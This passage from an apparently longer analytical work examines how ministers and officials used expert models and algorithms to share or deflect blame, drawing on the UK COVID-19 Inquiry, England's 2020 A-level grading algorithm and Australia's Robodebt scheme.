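Imperial published Report 9 on 16 March 2020. Its model projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain with no measures. If the government only slowed the epidemic, by isolating the sick and shielding the old, the model still projected around 250,000 deaths, and demand for intensive care several times what hospitals could provide. The report concluded that the whole population would have to reduce its contacts, possibly until a vaccine arrived.

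The government asked people to avoid unnecessary contact on the day Report 9 was published and ordered a lockdown on 23 March, so many people credited or blamed the report for the lockdown. But officials had already seen such figures. Eastern Eye's *Johnson listened to his scientists* describes a 2 March report by the modelling committee that warned of more than 500,000 deaths. If ministers had simply deferred to the models, they would presumably have reacted sooner.

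According to BBC News' *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*, Hallett found that government scientists underestimated how fast the virus was spreading. In the early days they advised against restrictions until infections were closer to their peak, so ministers who waited were, to that extent, following that advice.

A small error in estimating how fast the epidemic was growing had large effects. Ferguson later estimated that it had been doubling every 3.7 to 4.2 days in mid-March. At that rate, infections more than triple in a week. Dunton's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) reports the Inquiry's finding that a lockdown one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England's first wave. Garden Court North Chambers' *Covid-19 Inquiry’s Module 2 Report finds “inexcusable” mistakes and delayed lockdown* (2025) gives the reduction as 48 per cent. This counterfactual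 estimate depends on how people would have behaved if the order had come sooner.

Ministers told the public that they were "following the science". Some version of the phrase came up at 15 of the government's 30 press conferences between 17 March and 17 April. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry still held the politicians responsible for the delay. It concluded in *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) that all four UK governments often did "too little, too late".

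### October 2020 and 4,000 deaths a day

By September 2020 infections were rising again. On 21 September SAGE put a "circuit breaker", a lockdown of two or three weeks, at the top of a list of measures for the government to consider. The day before, Johnson had met Anders Tegnell, Sweden's state epidemiologist, and scientists who opposed tighter restrictions. A briefing paper for the chancellor, Rishi Sunak, called a circuit breaker "catastrophic" for the economy and advised him to "push back strongly". Hallett notes that the paper contained no analysis of what would happen to the economy without one.

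Johnson chose milder rules than his scientists had advised. This became public on 12 October, when SAGE published its September minutes, and the next day the leader of the opposition, Keir Starmer, called for a circuit breaker.

On 31 October he announced a four-week lockdown after all. At the press conference Vallance and Whitty showed a chart of several scenarios, one of which reached about 4,000 deaths a day in December. That scenario was weeks old and implied several times the actual number of deaths by the start of November. The modellers had drawn up the scenarios as drafts for planning, but Hallett found that the government used them as part of its public justification for the lockdown.

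Much of the criticism fell on the modellers. A newspaper headline in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's evidence (*INQ000212171*, 2023) called the figure an "apocalyptic forecast" that could be five times too high. Ferguson told the Inquiry that critics portrayed modellers as "relentlessly over-pessimistic doom-mongers". The chart also hurt the government. Theresa May, Johnson's predecessor as prime minister, told the Commons that the figures seemed to have been chosen to support the policy.

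May's complaint suggests that the model did not cause the decision. Some of the judges Esthappan interviewed cited a risk score when it supported their decision and disregarded it when it did not. Johnson similarly resisted the scientists for six weeks, then showed their most frightening chart once he had decided to do what they wanted. There were good reasons for a lockdown by then, including the rising number of people in hospital, so he did not need the outdated scenario to justify it.

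The chart did not protect Johnson from the Inquiry either, which criticised the earlier decision to hold out against a lockdown and had little interest in whether 4,000 was the right number. BBC News reports that Hallett called it "inexcusable" that ministers had repeated the mistakes of the spring, and that she found the lockdown came only when the government had lost control of the virus.

### December 2021 and the Omicron variant

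Ministers had their clearest opportunity to go against the models during the Omicron wave. On 15 December 2021, SPI-M-O (2021) estimated that Omicron infections were doubling about every two days, an elevenfold increase in a week. The minutes of the *Ninety-ninth SAGE meeting on COVID-19, 16 December 2021* (2021) record that infections were growing faster than in March 2020, and that England almost certainly had hundreds of thousands of new infections a day. According to the journalist Fraser Nelson, SAGE's published documents gave a range of 600 to 6,000 deaths a day unless the government did more.

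The range was so wide because nobody knew how severe Omicron was. SPI-M-O pointed out that a 20 per cent reduction in severity would lead to four times as many people in hospital as an 80 per cent reduction. If a wave of the older variant would have put 1,000 people in hospital, Omicron would put 800 there in the first case and 200 in the second. There was little data on severity, and slides in the evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) show that England had recorded just 105 hospital admissions with Omicron by 10 December.

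England had already brought back face masks, working from home and COVID passes for large events. The Cabinet met on 20 December and declined to go further. Johnson said the data did not yet justify more restrictions but that he might still act. A week later, the government confirmed that no new restrictions would come before the new year. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland tightened their rules after Christmas.

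The worst scenarios did not come true. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* reports more than 30,000 deaths with COVID-19 in the UK from November 2021 to June 2022, an average of about 125 a day. The Inquiry still found that the governments' approach carried "an element of risk". Their decisions looked good afterwards partly because Omicron turned out to be mild. Ministers had some reason to hope it would be, but they could not have known.

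Most of the blame again went to the modellers. Nelson argues that they ignored evidence from South Africa that Omicron was mild, and that Britain nearly locked down because of scenarios that even the modellers may not have found credible. In a public exchange with Nelson that December, Graham Medley, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, explained that the committee generally modelled what the government asked for, and that decision-makers were mainly interested in situations that would require a decision. Scenarios chosen this way will look too gloomy to anyone who reads them as forecasts. Medley later told Nelson that the people he briefed had understood this.

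The modellers had only described what might happen, so the Cabinet did not, strictly speaking, override a recommendation. But ministers evidently felt able to do less than the scenarios seemed to warrant, and some were proud of it. Sunak told Nelson in August 2022, while campaigning to become prime minister, that he had flown home early from California and argued against a lockdown.

Ministers may still have been worried about blame. On 14 December about 100 Conservative MPs had voted against COVID passes, and Johnson was already in trouble over reports of parties in Downing Street during earlier lockdowns. His own party would have attacked new restrictions immediately, whether or not they were necessary.

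An adapted version of the care-home inspector's model fits the prime minister's position. Let p again be the probability that the warning is wrong. Suppose restrictions bring him 6 units of blame whether or not the warning is right, and a disaster after inaction brings 10. His expected blame is then 6 if he acts and 10(1 − p) if he does not. A prime minister who cares only about blame should reject restrictions once p is above 40 per cent. At 45 per cent, he would reject them while believing that the country probably needed them. A minister can therefore avoid blame by ignoring a model if the people who could remove him dislike what it implies.

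### Who was responsible for "following the science"

The phrase "following the science" can mean only that ministers paid attention to evidence, but it can also imply that the scientists in effect made the decision.

Several people close to events thought ministers benefited from the second meaning. Alex Thomas, an expert witness whom Hallett cites, suggested that decision-makers used the phrase as a "shield" to hide their part in unpopular decisions. Vallance said there was some dependency on the advice and that people wanted to "slightly hide behind this at times". Arlene Foster, then first minister of Northern Ireland, described the approach as "something of a comfort blanket for society in general". Her remark suggests a more innocent purpose, because a frightened public was more likely to obey harsh rules if it believed experts supported them. Vallance, too, thought the phrase was probably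 meant to show that ministers were listening.

Not everyone accepted that the phrase "following the science" shifted responsibility. Robin Swann, Northern Ireland's health minister, said that scientists gave advice and politicians considered it before making the decision. Johnson told the Inquiry that he had seen the limits of the phrase from 28 February 2020, because only elected politicians could settle the moral and political dilemmas involved. If so, his government kept using it at press conferences for weeks after he had recognised the problem.

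Ministers also chose when to invoke the science. They gave heavy weight to the economy when they relaxed restrictions in the summer of 2020. That August they subsidised restaurant meals through Eat Out to Help Out, which the Inquiry found was "devised in the absence of any scientific advice", according to BBC News. In September they resisted the circuit breaker. These exceptions are inconsistent with a real belief that scientists should decide. Ministers may have been looking for cover, or they may have weighed several kinds of advice and described the process badly.

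In the first months of the pandemic, outsiders could not check the scientific advice that ministers cited, because SAGE did not publish all its minutes until 29 May 2020. Once SAGE began publishing its minutes regularly, they could embarrass the government, as they did that October.

Hallett concluded that the phrase obscured ministers' accountability by implying that scientists had dictated policy, and that this might have contributed to the abuse and threats some scientists suffered. She preferred "informed by the science", and recommended that governments publish scientific, economic and social advice as early as possible in an emergency. The UK Government (2026) broadly agreed with her recommendations but kept the right to withhold advice, and listed public opinion among the factors it would consider. A future government could therefore still cite advice that the public cannot see.

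### Where the blame ended up

The Inquiry criticised politicians and their staff most harshly. Newswav's *Johnson and Cummings oversaw ‘toxic and chaotic’ Downing Street* reports its findings that Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser, had tried to make decisions that belonged to the prime minister, and that Matt Hancock, the health secretary, had a reputation for "overpromising and underdelivering" and had not been candid enough about how well prepared the country was. Markson (2025), in *Covid Inquiry*, adds that Chris Wormald, the department's most senior civil servant, failed to correct the false impression Hancock gave. Hallett recorded errors by the scientists but said they deserved the country's "unreserved thanks".

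Some of those criticised rejected this. Cummings blamed the scientists and called the report a cover-up. Johnson suggested shredding it, according to Newswav's *Johnson says Covid inquiry that criticised chaos in his government muddled*, while former minister Michael Gove apologised on behalf of the government and the Conservative party.

Scientific advice did not protect ministers from an official inquiry, if they hoped it would. But the inquiry's findings came more than three years after Johnson had left office for reasons unrelated to the models. In 2020 and 2021, when blame could still have forced ministers out of their jobs, newspapers and members of the public directed a good deal of it at the scientists. Nobody can say how much more blame ministers would have faced if they had never mentioned science.

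### Sweden's delegation to its experts

Sweden went further than Britain in leaving decisions to experts. Swedish agencies are traditionally more independent of ministers, and the government relied heavily on its Public Health Agency. The agency favoured voluntary measures over lockdowns, and Anders Tegnell, the state epidemiologist, became the public face of Sweden's policy. If leaving decisions to experts protects ministers from blame, it should have protected Swedish ministers.

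In February 2022, Sweden's government-appointed Corona Commission concluded that the country had been right to rely mainly on voluntary measures but should have taken earlier and stronger action in the first months. It criticised the government for depending too one-sidedly on the Public Health Agency's assessments, for which the director-general alone was ultimately responsible, and said the government should have taken charge of the crisis from the start. An earlier commission report, on the many deaths among old people in care, had also placed ultimate responsibility on the government and its predecessors.

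The commission treated deference to experts as one of the government's failures. A minister who accepted an AI system's advice without testing it could expect similar criticism, at least from an investigation with time to examine how the decision was made.

### Fear of blame or uncertainty

There is little sign of defensive deference in March 2020. Johnson doesn't seem to have understood the models well enough to form a considered objection. In private notes obtained by the Inquiry, Vallance wrote on 4 May that the prime minister was "clearly bamboozled" by a discussion of schools, and on 22 July that he "just couldn't get" the idea of doubling times. Helen MacNamara, then the deputy cabinet secretary, said that many ministers lacked confidence in their ability to understand technical material. People in that position may defer simply because they have no better basis for a decision.

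Ministers who suspected that a lockdown would do more harm than good also had no official estimate to support their view. The Treasury told the Inquiry that it could not meaningfully model the overall economic cost of a lockdown, and nobody had set up an economic equivalent of SAGE. The lack of an estimate would encourage deference in a minister who was merely uncertain, and even more in one who was afraid of blame, so it does not help to distinguish between the two motives.

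October 2020 is a better candidate for defensive deference, because Johnson had openly doubted the case for a lockdown and changed his mind repeatedly before ordering one. He may have given in because he feared blame for overflowing hospitals, or he may have reasonably changed his view as the evidence got worse. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing what he thought the odds were on 31 October. Johnson's account cannot settle that, because he gave it after the event to an inquiry into his conduct.

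There is only weak evidence that ministers' decisions changed because they expected scientific advice to protect them from blame. They departed from that advice in September 2020 and again in December 2021, when their party or the Treasury opposed it. The evidence that they expected protection is somewhat stronger, although it comes mostly from advisers and expert witnesses, not from ministers' own admissions.

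Ministers could ask for different scenarios, invite dissenting scientists to Downing Street, delay publication of the advice and decide how to describe it on television. A caseworker, such as a Polish clerk who disagreed with an applicant's profile, could do none of this. Ministers' power over the advice made it easier for them to depart from it and harder to argue afterwards that they had had no choice.

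## England's A-level grading algorithm, 2020

In 2020, the government cancelled A levels, the exams that decide most university places at 18, and GCSEs, which pupils take at 16. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, designed a statistical algorithm to grade individual pupils instead. Pupils received their A-level results on 13 August, and the government abandoned the algorithm on 17 August.

Ofqual's board and the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, were responsible for the decisions about the algorithm. No official reviewed each pupil's grade and chose whether to override it, so no caseworker could defer to the algorithm to avoid blame.

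### How the algorithm set grades

Teachers sent the exam boards the grade they thought each pupil would most likely have achieved, and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual's technical report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), explains why Ofqual did not simply use the teachers' grades. Those grades would have raised the share of A-level entries graded A or better from 25.2 per cent in 2019 to 37.7 per cent. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how pupils would do on a good day. Ofqual trusted the rankings more because research suggests teachers are better at comparing pupils than at predicting their results.

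In most classes, therefore, the algorithm used the ranking and disregarded the teachers' grades. Each school's past results determined how many of each grade it could have. The main formula was

P = c + r(q − p).

In an invented school, 20 per cent of history pupils got an A or better over the previous three years (c). This year's class of 20 did slightly better at GCSE than earlier ones. National patterns suggest that 27 per cent of pupils with this year's GCSE results would get at least an A (q), compared with 22 per cent of pupils with their predecessors' results (p). The difference of 5 percentage points raises the school's prediction (P) to 25 per cent, or five pupils. The remaining term, r, reduces this adjustment if some pupils' GCSE results are missing. Here none are, so r is 1.

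Repeating the calculation for every grade might give the class the following results, leaving aside a final step that aligned grades nationally.

| Grade | Grades the teachers proposed | Grades the algorithm allowed |
|---|---|---|
| A* | 2 | 1 |
| A | 5 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 6 |
| D | 2 | 2 |
| E | 0 | 1 |

The algorithm assigns these grades in order of rank. The teachers proposed an A for the pupil ranked sixth, but the A* and the four As go to the five pupils above her, so she gets a B. Seven of the 20 pupils drop a grade. The pupil ranked last gets an E because about one in 20 earlier pupils did, although the teachers thought nobody in this class would.

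Ofqual considered this method too unreliable for small classes. If a school had fewer than about 15 pupils in a subject, counting both current and past entries, the algorithm gave more weight to the teachers' grades. In the smallest classes it used those grades unchanged. If the same school had four pupils taking Latin, they would keep the grades their teacher had proposed.

### Which pupils lost grades

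In the Education Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020) of 16 September, the MP Ian Mearns said that just under 40 per cent of grades had been lowered, and Williamson did not dispute the figure. Ofqual reported that 96.4 per cent of final grades were within one grade of the teachers' proposal, so nearly all the lowered grades fell by only one, though that can be enough for a pupil to lose a university place.

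The exemption for small classes made a large difference between subjects, as Ofqual's figures show.

| Subject | Schools and colleges with very small classes | Rise in grades A and A* since 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Music | 68.9% | 16.5 points |
| German | 69.7% | 13.3 points |
| Mathematics | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Psychology | 8.3% | 0.5 points |

The algorithm also favoured private schools, as Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, acknowledged in the Education Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020) of 2 September. Small classes benefited, and large sixth-form colleges, which educate many poorer pupils, had few of them. Tom Hunt, a Conservative MP, complained that top grades had risen significantly in private schools but not in comprehensives. Taylor replied that the algorithm had reduced private schools' advantage. Both could be right, because Hunt was comparing the results with the previous year's, while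 Taylor was comparing them with the grades teachers had proposed.

A similar disagreement arose over social class. Robert Halfon, the committee's chair, cited government figures showing that the algorithm had reduced the share of poorer pupils with a C or above by 10.4 percentage points from their teachers' proposals, compared with 8.3 points for better-off pupils. Ofqual answered that the gaps between groups in the final results were similar to those in earlier years. That is a reasonable test of whether the algorithm added bias, but it did little to reassure pupils who compared their results with the grades their teachers had proposed.

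Taylor gave the committee an example of why even an unbiased algorithm would cause resentment. If 1,000 pupils each have an 80 per cent chance of an A, about 200 of them will miss it in a normal exam. The algorithm had to determine in advance which pupils those would be. Taylor estimated that about a third of pupils would have received a grade one higher or one lower if they had sat the exam. Ofqual found this comparable to the inconsistency of ordinary marking. But pupils who do badly in an exam have had a chance to affect the result, while pupils disappointed in 2020 could blame only the people who had decided how to grade them.

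### The minister's direction and the warnings

On 16 March, Ofqual sent ministers a paper setting out the options. Its first choice was to hold exams with pupils spaced apart, and its second was to delay them. Calculated grades came third, and Ofqual warned that adjusting teachers' estimates fairly for every pupil would be "challenging, if not impossible".

Williamson cancelled the exams two days later. Taylor told the Education Committee that Williamson had done so without consulting Ofqual further. But Williamson and one of his officials described a meeting with Ofqual on 17 March and a phone call on 18 March. Williamson said that by then the chief regulator, Sally Collier, had made it clear that exams were not viable. During the House of Commons' *Awarding of Qualifications* (2020) debate on 9 September, an MP asked him to explain such inconsistencies.

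In his formal direction of 31 March, *Letter from Secretary of State for Education to Sally Collier*, Williamson (2020) told Ofqual to ensure, as far as possible, that grades followed "a similar profile to that in previous years". Because teachers then proposed generous grades, this instruction made widespread downgrading almost inevitable. To keep the share of A and A* grades at its 2019 level, any method would have had to lower about 90,000 of the A and A* grades that teachers proposed.

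Ofqual had to take the direction into account but did not have to obey it. Taylor said that Ofqual could refuse a policy that contradicted its legal duties, which included maintaining standards and public confidence. Ofqual chose to comply. According to Robert Halfon, Taylor confirmed that Ofqual had the final say over the algorithm's design, though the department was closely involved through a board that also included the exam boards.

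Ministers received several more warnings. A paper for a ministerial group on 1 May identified the risk of widespread dissatisfaction with the grades. The Education Committee warned of unfairness in July. Jon Coles, who ran a large group of schools, wrote to Williamson, who met him. On 7 August officials briefed the prime minister's office on the danger to outstanding pupils in weaker schools and to schools whose results were improving. The day before the results came out, Halfon warned of "a huge social injustice" in Politics Home (2020).

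Outside experts could not check the whole algorithm in time. The committee had asked Ofqual to publish it well before results day, but Ofqual withheld the precise details. *Letter to heads of centre summer 2020 results* explains that some schools might have used them to work out their results early.

Ministers had reasons to persist that were unrelated to avoiding blame. Keeping grades similar to those of other years would be fairer to earlier and later year groups. Williamson also feared that relying on teachers alone would harm pupils from poor and ethnic minority backgrounds. Ministers in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had chosen similar systems, and Williamson told the committee that Labour had also supported the idea.

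### From results day to the reversal

Scotland's pupils received their results first, and the Scottish government withdrew the adjusted grades on 11 August after a public outcry. Williamson responded by letting pupils in England appeal to receive their grade from a "valid" mock exam (a practice exam held at school) if it was higher than the algorithm's. Ofqual advised him that it could not be confident of making this work, because few pupils had sat a full set of mock papers under exam conditions.

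Williamson nevertheless defended the results on 13 August. In a second direction, *Letter from Secretary of State for Education to Sally Collier 13 August* (Williamson, 2020), he expressed confidence that the approach "which Ofqual has designed" would give the vast majority of pupils the grades they deserved. This wording distanced him somewhat from the algorithm, but it was accurate, and he also wrote in the letter that the exam boards had adjusted the grades in line with his own March direction.

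At about 3 pm on Saturday 15 August, Ofqual published rules for the mock exam appeals, which it had agreed with the department. According to Taylor, Williamson phoned that evening to say that the rules did not reflect government policy and to ask Ofqual's board to reconsider. The board met at about 10 pm, and Ofqual took the rules off its website. Williamson told the Education Committee that he had approved the rules and never asked Ofqual to remove them, but had wanted them to be more generous.

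By Sunday evening the board had decided to abandon the algorithm. Under the policy announced the next day, pupils received the higher of the teachers' grade and the algorithm's grade (*Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020). This override of the whole system brought its own complaints. Pupils at schools that had proposed cautious grades now competed for university places with pupils from more generous schools. David Simmonds, a Conservative MP, said he had received more complaints about the reversal than about the original A-level results.

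### Who took the blame

Camden's *Ofqual fundamental mistake to believe algorithm grades would ever be acceptable* reports that Boris Johnson blamed a "mutant algorithm" later that month. The algorithm had largely done what Williamson asked, though Johnson's phrase suggests that it had gone wrong in a way nobody intended. The share of A and A* grades rose by 2.4 percentage points, instead of the 12.5 points that the teachers' proposals implied. When Mearns asked at what point the algorithm had mutated, Michelle Meadows, Ofqual's research director, replied that she did not believe it ever had.

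Taylor denied that a better algorithm would have prevented the crisis. He apologised and accepted a share of the responsibility, but said the fundamental mistake was believing that the public would ever accept grades calculated in this way. That explanation also spreads the blame, because it gives more weight to the decision to cancel exams than to Ofqual's design.

Collier resigned in the last week of August. Jonathan Slater, the education department's permanent secretary (its most senior civil servant), lost his job after Johnson decided the department needed new official leadership. Williamson stayed until September 2021, when Johnson removed him in a reshuffle. At the hearing a year earlier, Halfon had repeatedly asked him whether Ofqual or his own officials had got it wrong. Williamson praised their work and would not give a direct answer.

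### Protection from the algorithm and from the regulator

The algorithm gave ministers very little protection from blame. Before results day, it meant they did not have to decide which pupils should lose grades. Once pupils saw their results, that protection lasted at most four days. With his remark, Johnson tried to use the algorithm as an excuse afterwards, but there is little sign that it worked. MPs still questioned Williamson about his own decisions. By mid-September he was promising them that there were no "algorithm plans" for the following year's exams, so he evidently regarded the word "algorithm" as a liability.

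Ofqual's independence was more useful to Williamson in avoiding blame than the algorithm was. He told the committee that Ofqual was "more answerable to you" than to him, and he attributed the decision to abandon the algorithm to Ofqual's advice and its board. Delegating to Ofqual would have protected him in much the same way if it had used panels of examiners. If his own department had designed and run the same algorithm, Johnson could still have called it a "mutant", but Williamson could not have pointed to Ofqual.

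Even so, the existence of a regulator does not explain why Williamson kept his job, because England also had one in 2002, when Estelle Morris resigned as education secretary after an earlier grading crisis. Johnson chose to keep Williamson, and the committee's hearings do not establish why. Williamson may also have benefited from making the same mistake as others, as fund managers do when they copy one another. He reminded the committee several times that all four UK governments, led by different parties, had chosen calculated grades and had similar problems.

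The arrangement also protected Ofqual, though not Collier. Taylor argued that an independent regulator should not have ignored the minister's policy merely because it doubted that the public would accept the results. Ofqual could therefore point to Williamson's direction, just as he could point to its independence. Halfon complained of "blurred lines on accountability" and suggested bringing Ofqual back into the department.

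This does not show that Williamson followed the algorithm against his own judgment. He told the committee that on the eve of the results he had thought the system fair, although he worried about some individual pupils, and no private record in the evidence contradicts him. Ofqual came closer to defensive deference, since it carried out a policy that it had ranked third and had warned might be impossible to make fair. But Ofqual was deferring to a minister, not an algorithm, and Taylor said it did so because elected politicians should make such decisions.

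## Australia's Robodebt scheme

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used an automated process, which became known as Robodebt, to recover money from people it believed it had overpaid in welfare benefits. As in England's grading crisis, a formula produced the results and no official had to review each one. The scheme was unlawful. Scott Morrison, who took the proposal to Cabinet as social services minister, cited his officials rather than the formula in his defence, saying they had assured him that the scheme needed no new law.

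### How averaging created false debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the scheme used tax office records of annual earnings. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the Department of Human Services used income averaging, which divided the year's earnings by 26 as if the person had earned the same amount every fortnight. If the average was higher than the person had reported for a fortnight on benefits, the department asked for evidence to explain the difference. It demanded repayment from people who could not provide it.

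Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, or A$26,000 in total. She then loses her job, claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and correctly reports no earnings. Under a simplified rule, the benefit is A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, so she is entitled to the full A$600. Averaging spreads her A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, as if she had earned A$1,000 in each. That would cut her benefit by A$450 a fortnight, creating a false debt of A$5,850 over the 13 fortnights she claimed.

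If she had really earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hidden it, she would owe exactly that sum, and her annual tax total would be the same. The total therefore cannot show whether a claimant was honest. An analysis by the policy researcher Peter Whiteford, described in ANU Reporter, found that almost nobody with earnings on these benefits earned a completely stable amount.

Staff had used income averaging before Robodebt, but only as a last resort. A compliance officer would normally contact the person first and look for information elsewhere. Robodebt ended that search and automatically applied averaging to people who did not respond. Recipients had to disprove the debt, and because the scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year, some needed evidence of earnings more than five years old.

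Dropping the search made a much larger operation possible. The original plan was for 866,857 reviews and savings of about A$1 billion. By late 2016 the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ.

*Accountability and justice* estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, or roughly A$2,000 each. Some lost far more. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) reports that in 2017 the government took A$11,500 without warning from the bank account of Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse who had agreed to a payment plan.

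In 2020 the government cancelled the debts. That November, it agreed to settle a class action by repaying A$751 million plus A$112 million in interest, according to The Conversation. Claimants later appealed that settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. The Federal Court approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026. Services Australia expects the first payments between October 2026 and March 2027, according to its *New robodebt class action settlement*.

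### How the legal warning dropped out

Human Services designed the scheme, but a separate Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy. In 2014 Social Services obtained legal advice that using averaging to calculate benefits might be inconsistent with the law. Two inquiries traced what happened to this warning: the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, and the anti-corruption commission's investigation.

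On 12 February 2015 Human Services sent Morrison a brief which, in the Royal Commission's reading, acknowledged that the plan relied on averaging and would need new legislation. Morrison told the departments to develop the plan further. On 27 February Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, told two Social Services officials that the revised version would not involve averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that this was deliberate deception. Withnell also deleted a reference to averaging from the paper for Cabinet and added a statement that the method of assessing income would not change.

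By 25 March, when a Cabinet committee approved the scheme, the two officials had realised that it did involve averaging. But they had accepted Human Services' argument that this was no different in principle from the old use of averaging as a last resort, so they no longer thought the scheme needed new legislation. The warning disappeared partly because Withnell misled colleagues and partly because those colleagues changed their minds. The paper that reached ministers did not mention averaging and said that no new law was necessary.

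The standard defence of the scheme came to be that it was routine. In the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, Bill Shorten, a minister in the Labor government that set up the Royal Commission, quoted its finding of a "constant misrepresentation" that nothing had changed in how the government assessed income. Shorten recalled Morrison giving Parliament similar answers as prime minister. The defence had some basis, and the anti-corruption commission accepted that two officials who helped develop the scheme sincerely believed it. But it left out that the government had previously searched for evidence before averaging income.

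Ministers' protection from blame therefore came from two assurances given by people, that the scheme was lawful and that it was not new, and neither assurance depended on a computer's recommendation.

### Whether Morrison should have asked

Under the convention of ministerial responsibility, Morrison had to answer for what his department told Cabinet. The Royal Commission also criticised his own conduct. It found that he knew averaging was central to the plan and that Social Services had said it required new legislation. In the Commission's view, he "allowed Cabinet to be misled" because he failed to ask why the final paper stated the opposite without explanation.

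In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) answered that ministers must be able to rely on their departments for technical advice. He wrote, "I relied upon, and followed, that advice."

The anti-corruption commission largely agreed. It treated the final paper as a "warranty" from the heads of both departments that they had identified and explained every issue. Morrison was not a lawyer, the scheme was one of 51 proposals in a single budget submission, and departments often resolved early disagreements before the final version. The commission concluded that he was not at fault for failing to notice the problem.

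The inquiries partly addressed different questions, since a minister can neglect his duties without being dishonest. But they also disagreed about what would have happened if Morrison had asked. The Royal Commission thought that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, would have told him that Human Services had apparently dropped averaging. That answer should have alarmed a minister who knew the plan depended on averaging. The anti-corruption commission thought the department would have said that it now understood better how the scheme complied with the law, and that Morrison could reasonably have accepted this.

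Nobody can test either prediction. The anti-corruption commission also based its account of how heavily ministers relied on such papers largely on Morrison's testimony, although it noted that no other evidence contradicted him.

### How the scheme survived an investigation

By the end of 2016, critics were saying that averaging was inaccurate and possibly unlawful. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, began an inquiry in January 2017 and asked Social Services for its legal advice.

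The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) concludes that Wilson deliberately misled the Ombudsman. She left the 2014 advice out of the department's first reply. A second reply included it but suggested it was about a different proposal. In April the Ombudsman found that the scheme complied with the law. Human Services, which had paused the scheme in January, resumed averaging in August and continued until 2019, when the Solicitor-General advised that aspects of it were unlawful. The departments could therefore cite the Ombudsman's approval for more than two years.

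Fear of blame is easier to see in how Human Services treated a review by the consultancy PwC. The department paid for a final report but told PwC not to deliver it. The anti-corruption commission concluded that Malisa Golightly, a deputy secretary, had probably given the instruction because she feared a leak would damage the department's reputation. It described her as "obsessively concerned" about criticism of her own role. The minister received the same findings in a confidential presentation, so withholding the report mainly protected the department from public scrutiny.

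### What happened to officials and ministers

The Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees the conduct of federal officials, investigated 16 people for breaches of the public service code. In September 2024 it announced that 12 of them had committed 97 breaches. Its *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024) explains that several people had resigned or retired before or during the inquiries and so escaped penalties. The four people found in breach who still worked in the public service faced reprimands, fines or demotion, though one retired before the penalty took effect.

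The Australian Public Service Commission named only two people, both former heads of Human Services. It found that Kathryn Campbell failed to ensure that the department sought legal advice in 2017, and allowed averaging to resume when she knew or should have known that the debts might be wrong. It found that Renée Leon told the Ombudsman in March 2019 that the department's legal position was "not uncertain", and was slow to seek and act on the Solicitor-General's advice. As former department heads, they could not be punished, but for five years they must disclose the findings if asked when seeking work with the public service.

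The Royal Commission had also referred six people to the anti-corruption commission, which at first refused to investigate. In June 2024 it said an investigation was unlikely to produce significant new evidence and "would not add value in the public interest", as The New Daily (2024) reported. The anti-corruption commission's watchdog then found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. The former High Court judge Geoffrey Nettle reconsidered the decision, and the investigation began in April 2025. The anti-corruption commission published its findings in March 2026.

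| Person | Role in Robodebt | Public service code, 2024 | Anti-corruption commission, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Morrison | Social services minister in 2015 | Code does not cover ministers | No corrupt conduct |
| Kathryn Campbell | Head of Human Services in 2015 and 2017 | 12 breaches | No corrupt conduct |
| Renée Leon | Head of Human Services in 2018 and 2019 | 13 breaches | Not among the six |
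| Mark Withnell | Senior manager, Human Services | No named finding | Serious corrupt conduct |
| Serena Wilson | Deputy secretary, Social Services | No named finding | Serious corrupt conduct |
| Catherine Halbert | Senior official, Social Services | No named finding | No corrupt conduct |
| Annette Musolino | Chief lawyer, Human Services | No named finding | No corrupt conduct |

The commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because key admissions they had made to its investigators were inadmissible in a criminal court. Both had already retired. The attorney-general said every investigation arising from the Royal Commission had finished by mid-March 2026. The Point (2026) reports the Greens' complaint that the scheme's political and bureaucratic "architects" had "walked away scot-free".

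Ministers largely escaped formal penalties, but several were publicly criticised. Morrison apologised for the scheme as prime minister in June 2020, and the Royal Commission condemned his part in it in 2023, after he had lost office in the May 2022 election. His officials' assurances did not prevent that criticism, but they were central to his defence against the corruption allegation. Leaving the social services post in 2015 also protected him, because other ministers had to defend the scheme as it grew.

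The Royal Commission also criticised three of those ministers, Alan Tudge, Christian Porter and Stuart Robert, according to The Canberra Times. None was among the six people referred to the anti-corruption commission. According to RealKM's *Robodebt royal commission findings revealed, individuals referred for criminal prosecution*, Robert claimed credit for getting the legal advice and closing the scheme down. Tudge said his lawyers had found no basis for successfully prosecuting him.

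Leaving the public service protected officials from formal penalties better than any document in the files did. Campbell and Leon, who had left, were found to have committed 25 breaches between them but received no penalty, while officials who had stayed faced fines or demotion. The long delay between the decisions and the inquiries made it easier to leave.

### A scheme with nothing to override

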